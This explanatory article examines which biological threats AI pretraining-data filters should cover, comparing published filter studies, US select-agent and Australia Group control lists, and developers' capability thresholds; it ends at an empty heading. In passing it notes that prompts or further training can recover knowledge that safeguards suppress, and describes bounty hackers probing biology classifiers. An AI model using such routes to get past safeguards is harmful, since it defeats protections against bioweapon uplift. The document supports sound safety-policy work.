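# Which Biological Threats Should Training-Data Filters Cover? Toxins, Crop and Livestock Diseases, and Zoonotic Agents

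## What a training-data filter removes, and why its scope is a choice

A pretraining filter removes chosen documents from the text a language model first learns from. Several AI developers use such filters to keep knowledge about biological weapons out of their models. A filter's scope is the set of subjects its developer wants removed. Almost everyone who favours filtering would cover pathogens that could cause a human pandemic. They disagree about whether to cover toxins, diseases of crops and livestock, and research on infections that pass from animals to people.

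### Where the filter sits in training

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, the developer runs the model on a huge collection of documents split into short pieces called tokens. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next token gets a slightly higher probability. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model can write grammatical sentences, state facts and answer questions on whole subjects. The developer doesn't choose each fact the model learns, so the model will learn some virology if the collection includes virology papers.

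After pretraining, developers can also train the model to refuse dangerous questions or try "unlearning", which is further training that aims to damage particular knowledge. Much of the knowledge still stays in the weights, and a cleverly worded prompt or a little more training can bring it out again. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, attribute the weakness of all these later measures to how hard it is to remove a capability that a model gained in pretraining. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. A filter acts earlier, on the training documents, but a user can still paste the missing information into a prompt and the model can work with it there.

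### One filter, stage by stage

The most fully documented filter on biological text comes from researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several mid-sized language models from scratch, some on a full collection of about 410 million web documents and some on filtered versions of it.

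They borrowed their definition of the target from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a set of multiple-choice questions as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The paper states that the 1,520 biology questions focus mainly on transmissible agents with pandemic potential, with some material on lethal agents that do not spread between people, such as anthrax. The six categories are dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (rebuilding viruses from their genetic code), enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and knowledge that could widen access to pathogens. No category is specifically for toxins or for crop or livestock disease.

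The filter's first pass searches each document for words on a list, which takes very little computation even across hundreds of millions of documents. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues took 15,231 of the papers that Li and colleagues had gathered for the biology questions and had a language model extract scientific terms unlikely to occur in ordinary text. They then asked the same model whether each term, on its own, had to do with biological risk, which left 6,178 terms. Any document with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set. About 92% of documents passed this way, without further review.

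The remaining doubtful documents went to a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a document belongs to the target category. It was trained on the benchmark's biology papers as examples of the target, and on general biology papers, ordinary web pages and texts on computer hacking as harmless examples. Li and colleagues had collected the hacking texts as dangerous knowledge of another kind, but the texts counted as harmless here because hacking was outside this filter's scope. If any passage scored above about 0.01, the filter removed the whole document. This low threshold matched the team's stated preference for removing too much over removing too little. The entire procedure added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

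Every stage of the filter is based on the same set of papers. A farm-advice bulletin on a fungal disease of wheat passes immediately unless it contains two terms on the filter's list. If it does, the classifier compares it with examples from a benchmark centred on human pandemics, and the closest match is probably the general biology it was trained to let through. The final check has the same gap because O'Brien and colleagues measured success with the benchmark's own questions. A model that could answer any question about wheat disease but none about pandemic viruses would therefore appear perfectly filtered.

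The team writes that a real deployment needs precise boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and that drawing them usually leaves grey areas. It says it did not try to draw these boundaries and instead used the existing benchmark as its target.

By that measure the filter worked. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell from 43% to between 34% and 37%, depending on the variant. Blind guessing would score 25%. The average score on general-knowledge tests changed by less than two points. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as many as models whose only safeguards were added after initial training. These are good results for the subjects the benchmark covers, but they don't show whether the filter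 works on other subjects.

In practice the list includes terms that fall outside the definition. O'Brien and colleagues print a random sample of 100 terms, which includes viruses of poultry and pigs and everyday laboratory vocabulary such as "bioinformatics". In a stricter variant of the filter, two listed terms were enough to remove a document without further review. That variant cut about 8% of the main collection, very likely including some veterinary papers, although nobody had decided to target animal disease. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on an alternative to filtering, explains that keywords cannot separate dangerous from harmless knowledge because the two share vocabulary and concepts. A filter aimed at human pandemics will therefore remove some text on animal disease and keep the rest, depending on which words that text shares with the pandemic literature. Developers cannot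 rely on such a filter either to remove text on animal disease or to preserve it.

### Toxins, farm diseases and spillover

A toxin is a poisonous substance made by a living organism. It does not reproduce or spread from person to person. An example of a harmless document about toxins is a health department's leaflet on how to bottle vegetables at home without risking botulism.

Crop and livestock pathogens damage harvests, herds and trade, and many of them cannot infect people. The wheat bulletin falls into this category.

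A zoonotic agent is a pathogen that can pass from animals to people. Spillover occurs when a pathogen passes from one host species to another, here usually from animals to people, and spillover research studies where and how this happens. A typical harmless document would report how many wild ducks on a certain lake carry influenza viruses. O'Brien and colleagues give a real example that their filter removed, a popular article on the world's deadliest viruses whose summary mentions one that jumps from squirrels to people.

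These categories overlap. Bird flu kills poultry and sometimes infects people, so a veterinary report on it covers both a livestock disease and a zoonotic agent. Some moulds that attack grain also make toxins. Anthrax falls into all three categories because it is mainly a disease of grazing animals, people can catch it from them, and the bacterium does much of its damage through toxins. A developer who filters one category but not another therefore needs a rule for documents that belong to both.

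Li and colleagues sort biological knowledge by depth: general biology, which a model should keep; expert material that borders on the dangerous; and weapons knowledge. They wrote their questions about the expert material because they reasoned that it contains the precursors and components of weapons knowledge, and that a benchmark built on it would be safe to publish. Under this scheme, bringing toxins into scope would put some specialist toxicology at risk of removal but should leave the bottling leaflet alone. A working filter may not be that exact, and the squirrel article suggests that this one was not.

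Testing a model on a subject and removing that subject are also separate decisions. Li and colleagues' benchmark includes 412 questions on chemical weapons and explosives as well as its biology questions, but they did not try to make models unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. Toxins are on the border between biology and chemistry, so a developer who copies only the biology part of the benchmark, as O'Brien and colleagues did, may leave toxins out without having discussed them.

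### Filters on text and exclusions from genetic data

Some accounts of "filtered" biology models concern systems such as Evo 2 and ESM3, which learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than prose. These sequences are long strings of letters that stand for chemical building blocks. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for the open version of ESM3 excludes a large set of viral proteins.

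Scope is easier to state for sequence data because databases label entries with their source organism, so a developer can set the scope by naming a taxonomic group. Maiwald and colleagues defined six nested sets of proteins to exclude, ranging from those of all viruses and their close relatives to those of influenza A alone. One step narrows the exclusion from viruses that infect any eukaryote to viruses that infect humans, so viruses that infect only crops or livestock are no longer excluded. Excluding viruses, however broadly, does little about toxins from bacteria and plants or about fungal diseases of crops.

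Reports differ even on the scope of the Evo 2 exclusion. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes it as covering viruses known to infect humans, a much smaller set. Excluding viruses from sequence data also doesn't affect what a language model learns, because a veterinary manual can teach it a good deal about an animal virus without including any sequences.

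### What developers say their filters target

The companies that build the most capable language models describe their training-data filters only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says that its classifiers remove "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) material, among other material. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company reused those filters for its open-weight models and aimed them "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". That phrase does not make clear whether the filters removed a paper on a cattle disease.

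In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove harmful CBRN information from training data. They compared several ways of scoring documents and chose a small language model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. They used it to score every document and removed those above a threshold. Filtering reduced the pretrained model's accuracy on harmful CBRN questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss.

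The CBRN label is wider than pandemics and could well include toxins, as either chemical or biological threats, but it doesn't make clear whether wheat diseases are covered. The harmful questions in this experiment again came from the benchmark by Li and colleagues, as did the prompts the team used to generate harmful sample documents for testing its classifiers. The researchers also read a sample of the flagged documents and found that it matched the information they wanted to remove. That check can reveal harmless documents removed by mistake, but not a subject that nobody thought to include, because the filter doesn't flag documents on that subject.

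Chen and colleagues found that a larger model, prompted with written rules about CBRN harm, did best at sorting the generated sample documents. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the combined filter no longer lowered the score for harmful knowledge and even raised it slightly. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the generated ones, and that the definition of harm has nuances that are hard to put into a prompt. If they are right, extending a filter to toxins would require collecting and labeling examples, not just adding "and toxins" to a written rule.

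O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had disclosed by August 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what they filtered, how much, or how they judged success. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI and co-wrote the study, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive", which she put down to competition and worries about copyright.

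Academic work on better filters does not fill the gap, because much of it tests on a substitute subject. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge while trying to preserve biology, since their models were too small to show dangerous abilities. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also targets medicine, and combines filtering with pushing the model away from unwanted knowledge during pretraining. Findings like these help a developer remove a subject once someone has chosen it.

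The alternatives to removal also require developers to decide what material to cover. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to confine what a model learns from certain texts to a separate part of its network, which the developer can later delete. Anthropic has not used this method in its released models. The biological category in the experiment was virology, so someone had to decide which texts counted as virology. The method in *Mark, Don't Erase* leaves dangerous sentences in the training text and puts a marker before each one, which requires someone to decide which sentences are dangerous.

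### Three positions on scope

Chan and colleagues observe that developers and policymakers lack clear, consistently applied boundaries around the model capabilities that create the greatest biological risk. There are three options for setting the scope of a text filter.

The narrowest scope covers only human pandemic threats. The benchmark by Li and colleagues is nearly that narrow, and any filter built on it tends to be too.

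A second position is that the filter should cover everything on the control lists, the official lists of pathogens and toxins whose export or possession governments restrict. The developer then does not have to draw up its own list.

The third approach sets scope by what a piece of knowledge would let someone do or how much harm could follow, whatever organism or substance it concerns. Chan and colleagues argue along these lines about tests of AI systems and DNA orders. They ask evaluators to prioritize capabilities tied to large-scale harm, and they ask companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous function as well as for resemblance to known threats. A text filter built on the same principle would need someone to judge the likely consequences of millions of documents.

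## How control lists treat toxins, animal diseases and plant diseases

A developer who wants to base a filter's scope on official control lists can draw on two main systems. The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, legally termed select agents and toxins. The Australia Group is an informal group of governments that agree on common lists of chemical and biological items. Each member then controls exports of those items under its own law. Both systems cover toxins, livestock diseases and crop diseases as well as human pathogens. But officials wrote them to regulate laboratories and shipments, and much of their detail makes sense only for physical items.

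### Two US departments and four lists

In the United States, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 requires the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. A part of the statute called the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act requires the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to do the same for threats to animals, plants and the products made from them. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the departments must review their lists at least every two years. They share responsibility for "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and animals.

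The published list therefore has four parts. HHS alone regulates the human agents and the toxins, under 42 CFR Part 73. The overlap agents appear in both departments' regulations. USDA alone regulates the animal list (9 CFR Part 121) and the plant list (7 CFR Part 331). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does the daily work for HHS, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) does it for USDA. Facilities that do research with listed agents must register, and the Federal Select Agent Program reports that 84% of them register with the CDC.

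The two departments judge candidates for the list by different criteria. HHS must consider how exposure affects human health, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. It may also add other criteria. Toxins are not contagious, but HHS can still list them if the other factors justify it, and nine of its 36 entries are toxins.

APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), the rule that last changed the agricultural lists, sets out USDA's criteria. They include an agent's effect on "the production and marketability of animal or plant products", so lost trade counts even if no person falls ill. Since the 2018 Farm Bill, USDA must also consider whether listing an agent would hinder research on the disease it causes, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of not listing it. The health criteria include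 no explicit test of this kind, though HHS may consider research under its power to add criteria.

Splitting the list between two departments puts some agents in unexpected places. Avian influenza virus is only on the animal list, although bird flu sometimes infects people. Neither department keeps a separate list of zoonotic agents. The overlap list comes closest, but it has only eight entries and omits plague and Ebola, which people can catch from animals, because HHS alone regulates them. A developer who wanted to find the zoonotic agents on the US list would have to collect them from three of its four parts.

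### The stricter top tier

APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2012) reorganised the agricultural lists by how readily someone could misuse each agent to harm people, animals or plants. An executive order reserves the most serious group, Tier 1, for the agents that pose the highest risk of being misused on purpose and could do the most damage, either by causing mass casualties or by devastating the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents need stronger security, an occupational health programme for their staff and a risk assessment that covers the agent.

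Fifteen of the 63 entries are in Tier 1. One is a toxin, and two are livestock viruses that pose little danger to people and presumably qualify through the economic part of the standard. None of the fifteen is a plant pathogen.

An agent's place in Tier 1 does not always mean that officials think it meets the Tier 1 standard. Botulinum neurotoxin is a Tier 1 toxin, and the bacteria that make it are a separate Tier 1 entry. In 2024 HHS proposed to move the bacteria down from Tier 1 because the organism itself does not normally cause disease. Nine of the 14 comments supported the proposal. In the final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (Federal Register, 2024), HHS agreed that the bacteria do not meet the standard but kept them in Tier 1, because laboratories would otherwise have had to work out which steps of an experiment fell under the rules for the organism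 and which under the stricter rules for its toxin. HHS expected this to cause confusion and make compliance harder to check. The decision is sensible for an inspection programme, but it means that a filter designer cannot treat Tier 1 as a reliable measure of how dangerous the government believes each agent or toxin to be.

The same rule moved Nipah virus up to Tier 1, against the advice of nine of the ten commenters. HHS cited the virus's spread between people, its fatality rate and its lasting effects on survivors. Nipah is an overlap agent, so both departments had to make the change. APHIS had mistakenly left it out of its own proposal and added it in the final rule to keep the two sets of regulations consistent.

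### Small amounts of toxin

US law also treats toxins differently from pathogens by exempting small amounts. A researcher, doctor, vet, manufacturer or distributor may hold a listed toxin without coming under the regulations, provided the total never exceeds a limit. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* gives the limits, which run from 1 milligram to 10 grams depending on the toxin. Live pathogens have no such allowance because a few bacterial cells can multiply into billions. Toxins cannot multiply, so the amount held caps the number of people it could harm.

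In 2024, HHS doubled the limit for conotoxins, a family of toxins, from 100 to 200 milligrams. The Department of Homeland Security had modelled how releasing different amounts of the listed toxins would affect public health. HHS saw that conotoxins had lethal doses comparable to those of other toxins with much higher limits, and concluded that the old limit was stricter than necessary. All eight comments on the change supported it.

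### What the latest US review removed, and why

The December 2024 rules, in force since 16 January 2025, removed five agents from the list. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*, these were three species of *Brucella* (bacteria that infect cattle, pigs, goats and sometimes people), African horse sickness virus, and one mould-like pathogen that attacks crops.

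The *Brucella* species were overlap agents until both departments decided that the protection from listing them did not justify making a common farm disease harder to study. HHS pointed to low mortality, rare spread between people and good treatments. APHIS added that farms can contain the disease and that the regulations had been slowing work on vaccines for wildlife. In its public announcement, APHIS (2024) put the research argument first, saying that lifting the barriers "will greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics". State vets and ranchers' groups had complained that existing tests produce false positives, and they expected better ones once more laboratories could work on the problem.

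The decision on African horse sickness was closer. One commenter wanted to keep the virus on the list because it kills a high share of infected horses and no vaccine is available in the United States. APHIS accepted those facts but replied that the law also requires a judgement about whether anyone is likely to use the agent for bioterrorism and what would follow if they did. The virus needs insects or similar carriers to pass between horses, which makes it hard to spread on purpose, and other countries have vaccines. APHIS therefore removed it despite its high death rate. The only comment on the crop pathogen favoured removal, and APHIS removed that too.

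HHS also declined to add anything. It considered four hantaviruses, which people catch mainly from rodents, but decided that because they spread little between people, it was unclear whether they pose a severe threat to public health. When a commenter asked why the list omits a subtype of influenza that caused a twentieth-century pandemic, HHS answered that it would keep assessing the list but make no change for now. Another commenter argued that a list of names is no longer suitable when agents can be engineered or unknown. HHS replied that the statute requires it to keep a list. HHS did go somewhat beyond natural species in November 2021, when it listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of the two SARS coronaviruses.

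Some administrative changes from the 2024 proposals are still pending. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting*, a trade article, describes a September 2026 notice inviting comments on a standard form for reporting listed agents found unregistered. The form would not change what the list covers.

### The Australia Group

The Australia Group had 15 member countries in 1985. *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*, a statement by Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, gives its current membership as 42 countries and the European Union. Participation is voluntary. Members agree on what to list, but the lists have no legal force until a government writes them into its own export law. In the chair's statement after its June meeting in Paris, the Australia Group (2026) stresses that participants keep sovereign control over licensing and judge the risk of each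 export themselves. Many countries outside the group also use the lists. Albania and Montenegro formally committed to the group's rules in 2025 without becoming members, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation sorts the items on the Australia Group's control lists into five categories. Two concern chemical weapons. The other three cover biological equipment with its related technology and software, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The human and animal lists used to be separate. *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the U.S. export licensing agency, describes how the United States rearranged its own entries after the Australia Group merged the two lists.

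National versions differ considerably. Defence Export Controls' *DSGL What's New* (2026) shows that Australia's list combines the Australia Group's entries with those of three other international arrangements and some controls of Australia's own. The UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025) prints the letter A beneath each entry that comes from the group. In the United States, some entries require a licence for every destination and others only for destinations outside the group. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), listed pathogens and toxins and their related technology required a licence for every destination until a rule of December 2023.

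Countries also take time to adopt changes to the Australia Group list. The November 2023 list already included neosaxitoxin, one of the toxins that cause shellfish poisoning. The United States began controlling it on 23 December 2024, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024). For at least thirteen months, a filter based on the Australia Group list would have had a slightly different scope from one based on the US version.

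In the latest edition of the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), dated 27 March, item 27 reads only "Item removed March 2026", with no reason given. The 2023 edition shows that the removed item was lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which people catch from mice and other rodents. The group dropped cholera toxin in 2022 but kept the cholera bacterium, and the list doesn't explain that decision either. The 2026 edition also explicitly covers pathogens and toxins synthesised from scratch, whereas the 2023 edition mentioned only natural, enhanced or modified ones.

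The Australia Group's list gives outsiders little explanation, whereas the US rules give detailed reasons for most of their removals. A developer can copy the Group's decisions but usually cannot tell from the list whether the reasons behind them would apply to a language model.

### The counts side by side

The figures below come from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins List* and the Australia Group's lists. The Australia Group covers plant pathogens in a separate document, the *List of Plant Pathogens for Export Control* (2022), whose core section includes fungi as well as the bacteria counted here.

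| System | Category | Entries | In Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agents | Human pathogens, HHS only | 27 | 8 |
| US select agents | Toxins, HHS only | 9 | 1 |
| US select agents | Overlap agents | 8 | 4 |
| US select agents | Animal pathogens, USDA only | 13 | 2 |
| US select agents | Plant pathogens, USDA only | 6 | 0 |
| Australia Group | Human and animal viruses | 57 | no tiers |
| Australia Group | Human and animal bacteria | 22 | no tiers |
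| Australia Group | Human and animal fungi | 2 | no tiers |
| Australia Group | Toxins | 22 | no tiers |
| Australia Group | Plant bacteria, core list | 5 | no tiers |

Entries vary in how much they cover. One covers the whole genus of Ebola viruses, and another covers five related toxins, while the US list has separate entries for the two forms of smallpox virus.

Even so, the Australia Group's lists are clearly wider. They include all nine US toxins and 13 others, among them aflatoxins, which moulds produce on stored grain and nuts, and microcystins, which come from blooms in lakes. They also include all 13 pathogens on the US animal list, plus the bacteria that cause typhoid and cholera and the viruses that cause rabies and yellow fever, none of which are on the US list. The group also keeps a "warning list" of seven further organisms. One is the tetanus bacterium, which the group admits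 is found everywhere but considers "worthy of special caution" because past weapons programmes acquired it.

The two systems also differ on particular agents. The Australia Group's list still includes the three *Brucella* species and African horse sickness virus, more than a year after the United States stopped regulating laboratories that hold them. It also includes the four hantaviruses that HHS declined to add. Part of the reason must be that the lists serve different purposes. HHS and USDA decide whether an agent is dangerous enough to justify a heavy burden on American laboratories. An export list identifies shipments that a government should look at before they leave. This is much less of a burden per item, so the list can be longer.

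### Materials, know-how and published information

The select agent regulations apply to physical agents and toxins and to the people who handle them. A laboratory must register to keep a vial of a listed bacterium, but not a textbook chapter about it. Weakened strains and inactive forms of toxins may be exempt, and diagnostic laboratories are exempt as long as they secure, destroy and report positive samples.

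Export controls cover more kinds of items. The Australia Group's lists cover pathogens as isolated live cultures or as material that someone has deliberately inoculated or contaminated with them, and toxins as isolated or extracted preparations. They also cover genetic material if it carries genes specific to a listed virus, codes for a listed toxin, or comes from a listed bacterium or fungus and could be a significant hazard or make another organism more harmful. That last condition depends on what the material can do as well as on which organism it comes from. But the group's examples of genetic material, such as chromosomes and plasmids, are all physical. Vaccines and licensed medicines made from botulinum toxin are exempt. Unlike the American list, the group's lists set no minimum quantity.

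The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) adds equipment such as high-containment laboratories and fermenters. It also covers some technology, which in export law means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. At the 2026 meeting, members discussed how to control transfers that involve no physical goods, such as a file sent by email.

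Export controls can cover very small quantities of harmless-looking items. The *Permit for the Export of Goods* (2026), from Australia's Defence Export Controls, lists 10 millilitres of inactivated bird flu serum, with associated control material and diagnostic kits. Veterinary laboratories use these supplies to identify the disease.

The Australia Group's controls on technology do not apply to information in the public domain or to basic scientific research. US export regulations also exclude published information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. An exporter may therefore need a permit for the serum but not for a journal article that describes the virus in detail.

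Exempting public-domain information is reasonable for export control, because a licence on an article achieves nothing once anyone abroad can download it. But most pretraining text comes from the public web, and filters address the concern that a model could gather scattered public facts and explain them to someone who would not have managed alone. A developer can borrow the names on a control list, but a filter that also adopted the list's public-domain rule would remove almost nothing. It would keep almost all the web documents in the *Deep Ignorance* study, including those the study's own filter was most meant to remove.

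### What a filter can take from the lists

Governments have treated toxins and agricultural diseases as security matters for decades, so a developer who includes them in a filter's scope is using an existing category of threat. The US statute goes further than the lists by making damage to trade a ground for control and requiring officials to weigh the harm that control does to research. Whether these precedents should determine a filter's scope is a separate question that depends partly on how using a list compares with judging consequences.

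These lists are difficult to use for sorting text because most entries carry conditions that cannot be applied to a document. A keyword filter built from them would match the names without checking the conditions. A quantity limit in milligrams, for example, cannot exempt a leaflet about botulism. Both systems control only the strains of avian influenza that cause severe disease in birds, but a survey of wild ducks may report mild and severe strains on the same page, or give no strain at all. Aflatoxin is on the Australia Group's list as an extracted preparation, but on the web the word appears mostly in advice on keeping grain dry.

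A filter based on a control list also inherits the list's gaps. The six plant pathogens on the US list mainly affect crops other than wheat, so a filter that followed the list exactly would remove a bulletin on a listed disease of rice or potatoes but would probably keep the farm bulletin on a wheat fungus, even though both give the same practical advice on spotting and reporting disease. The listing justifies regulating a laboratory that grows the rice pathogen, but it doesn't justify removing one bulletin from a model's training data and keeping the other.

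## The case for filtering only human pandemic threats

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for being especially worried about biology. The first is that a virus used in an attack could spread far beyond its original target, whereas other weapons have more local effects. Anthropic was explaining its tests and safeguards, not its choice of training data, but a developer can use the same reasoning to argue for a pretraining filter that covers only human pandemic threats.

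### Spread and falling barriers

Suppose each infected person infects two others. One case then leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth, with no further effort from the attacker. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, but the attacker's supplies don't limit the damage. A toxin can harm only as many people as the attacker's supply allows, which is why US law exempts small amounts of toxins.

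Anthropic's second reason is that the materials for biological work have become easier to get. Synthetic DNA is cheaper, suppliers sell standardised kits, and basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy. The difficulty of obtaining these things used to give society some unplanned protection. As that protection weakens, the main obstacle left is know-how, which a language model might supply.

Anthropic has some evidence on that last point. It gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the average score was 25% for the internet group and 63% for those using Claude Opus 4, although every participant still made critical errors. An earlier laboratory trial found no benefit from the model, but it is weak evidence either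 way because it had only eight participants and used basic procedures, which both groups did surprisingly well.

Physical barriers may also be higher than Anthropic's argument suggests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg report that, according to virologists, making synthetic viruses takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg found that developers' tests barely measure this obstacle, but still concluded that the danger was plausible enough to justify Anthropic's stronger safeguards.

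Cheaper equipment helps someone working on a cattle disease as much as someone working on a human one, so the second reason supports a focus on biology in general. The argument for filtering only human pandemic threats therefore depends on the first reason.

### Expected harm

Anthropic is more explicit about pandemics in the February report, where it writes that "for the time being we prioritize biological threats with pandemic potential". The reasoning is based on expected harm, the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons, and past attacks caused limited casualties. But a successful attack with a pandemic pathogen could be so destructive that even a small increase in its likelihood matters a great deal.

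Anthropic also considers how much of the harm an AI model would be responsible for. It leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of this part of the report because access to materials is a bigger obstacle for attackers than lack of knowledge. It includes chemical weapons but gives them lower priority. Anthropic believes a chemical attacker would probably need to carry out many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. An attacker with a pandemic pathogen might need to succeed only once, possibly without any warning signs.

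This is the best argument for a narrow filter because it gives reasons for ranking threats without assuming that other threats are harmless. A developer can accept that a toxin could kill many people and still decide that removing virology papers prevents more expected harm. But the ranking is provisional, since Anthropic says it will keep examining chemical threats and its estimate of the likelihood of attacks is very uncertain.

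### A target that a developer can define, test and defend

Supporters of a narrow filter can also point out that developers have limited time and few experts. Each subject a filter covers needs a definition, examples of harmful and harmless text, and a test of whether the filter worked. A team that covers one subject can do this more carefully than a team that covers four.

Defining which biology content to restrict can take a lot of work, as Anthropic found with Claude Fable 5. The company released the model in 2026 with a safeguard that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, including people who wanted help with their laboratory results or symptoms. Anthropic spent several weeks narrowing the safeguard, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote the rules separating restricted from permitted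 content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, diversions of biology questions fell by about 85%.

The same post gives an example of how hard it can be to draw a boundary around toxins. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule restricting work on venom has to account for such research.

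Fable 5's safeguard acts on questions as users ask them, so Anthropic could correct it while the model stayed in use. A mistake in a pretraining filter is harder to undo because the developer has to train the model again on the missing text. That is a good reason to define what the filter should cover before filtering, and a narrow definition is easier to settle.

Still, when Anthropic was unsure where the boundary should be, it started with a very wide one and narrowed it later rather than delay the model for weeks or months. The example supports careful definitions more clearly than it supports starting with a narrow filter.

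Testing also takes expert time. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic reports outside specialists' ratings of the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found the help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, one person's rating can change the overall assessment. If a company had the same number of experts also cover toxins, crop diseases and livestock diseases, it would know less about each.

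A narrow target also makes it easier to organise tests in which people try to defeat the safeguard. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new, generally applicable way past its biology classifiers. The hackers try to get informative answers to eight harmful questions, and more than 100 hackers have been active in an average month. Testing a wider safeguard would require more questions and reliable ways to judge the answers.

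### What companies' rules cover

If developers had fully adopted this position, their rules would probably mention pandemics. Most of the leading companies publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs more study or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collects the thresholds of six member companies as of May 2025. The Forum, an industry body, found that these were variations on the question of whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

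The table below summarises the thresholds that the Forum printed.

| Company | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | Severity stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Non-experts | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | None |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; state programmes with moderate resources | Obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons; greatly improve a state's ability to develop them | None |
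| Google DeepMind | People or groups with few resources | Use scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses | A mass casualty event |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Carry out complex chemical and biological work | None |
| Microsoft | People from low skill to PhD level | Develop known or novel CBRN threats | "Highly dangerous" for some novel threats |
| OpenAI | Novices; experts | Create known biological or chemical threats; develop novel ones | "Highly dangerous" for novel threats |

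None of these thresholds mentions pandemics, requires person-to-person spread, or specifies a target species. A toxin could meet most of them as a chemical or biological weapon, and a deliberately spread crop disease could count as a biological threat under several.

Google DeepMind's wording covers the narrowest range of consequences. In a mass casualty event, many people are killed or injured, which seems to exclude a disease that only destroys harvests or herds, unless hunger follows. The wording doesn't exclude toxins, because a weapon can cause mass casualties without being contagious. The Forum omitted several of Meta's scenarios from the table, so Meta's full framework may state a severity where the table shows none.

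OpenAI's Critical threshold, its highest, may be wider than the company intended. A model reaches it if it can be connected to equipment and complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human intervention. Read literally, that phrase could include a regulated livestock virus that has never made a person ill.

Companies also use different baselines to judge how much a model helps an attacker. In May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed year prevents a company from treating a new model as harmless merely because other models have become equally capable. The choice of baseline affects how soon safeguards apply, but not which organisms count.

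Companies use the thresholds to judge when a finished model has become dangerous enough to need protection, not to define what a filter should remove. A company could adopt a threshold that covers every CBRN weapon and still filter only virology from its training data.

### The rules since May 2025

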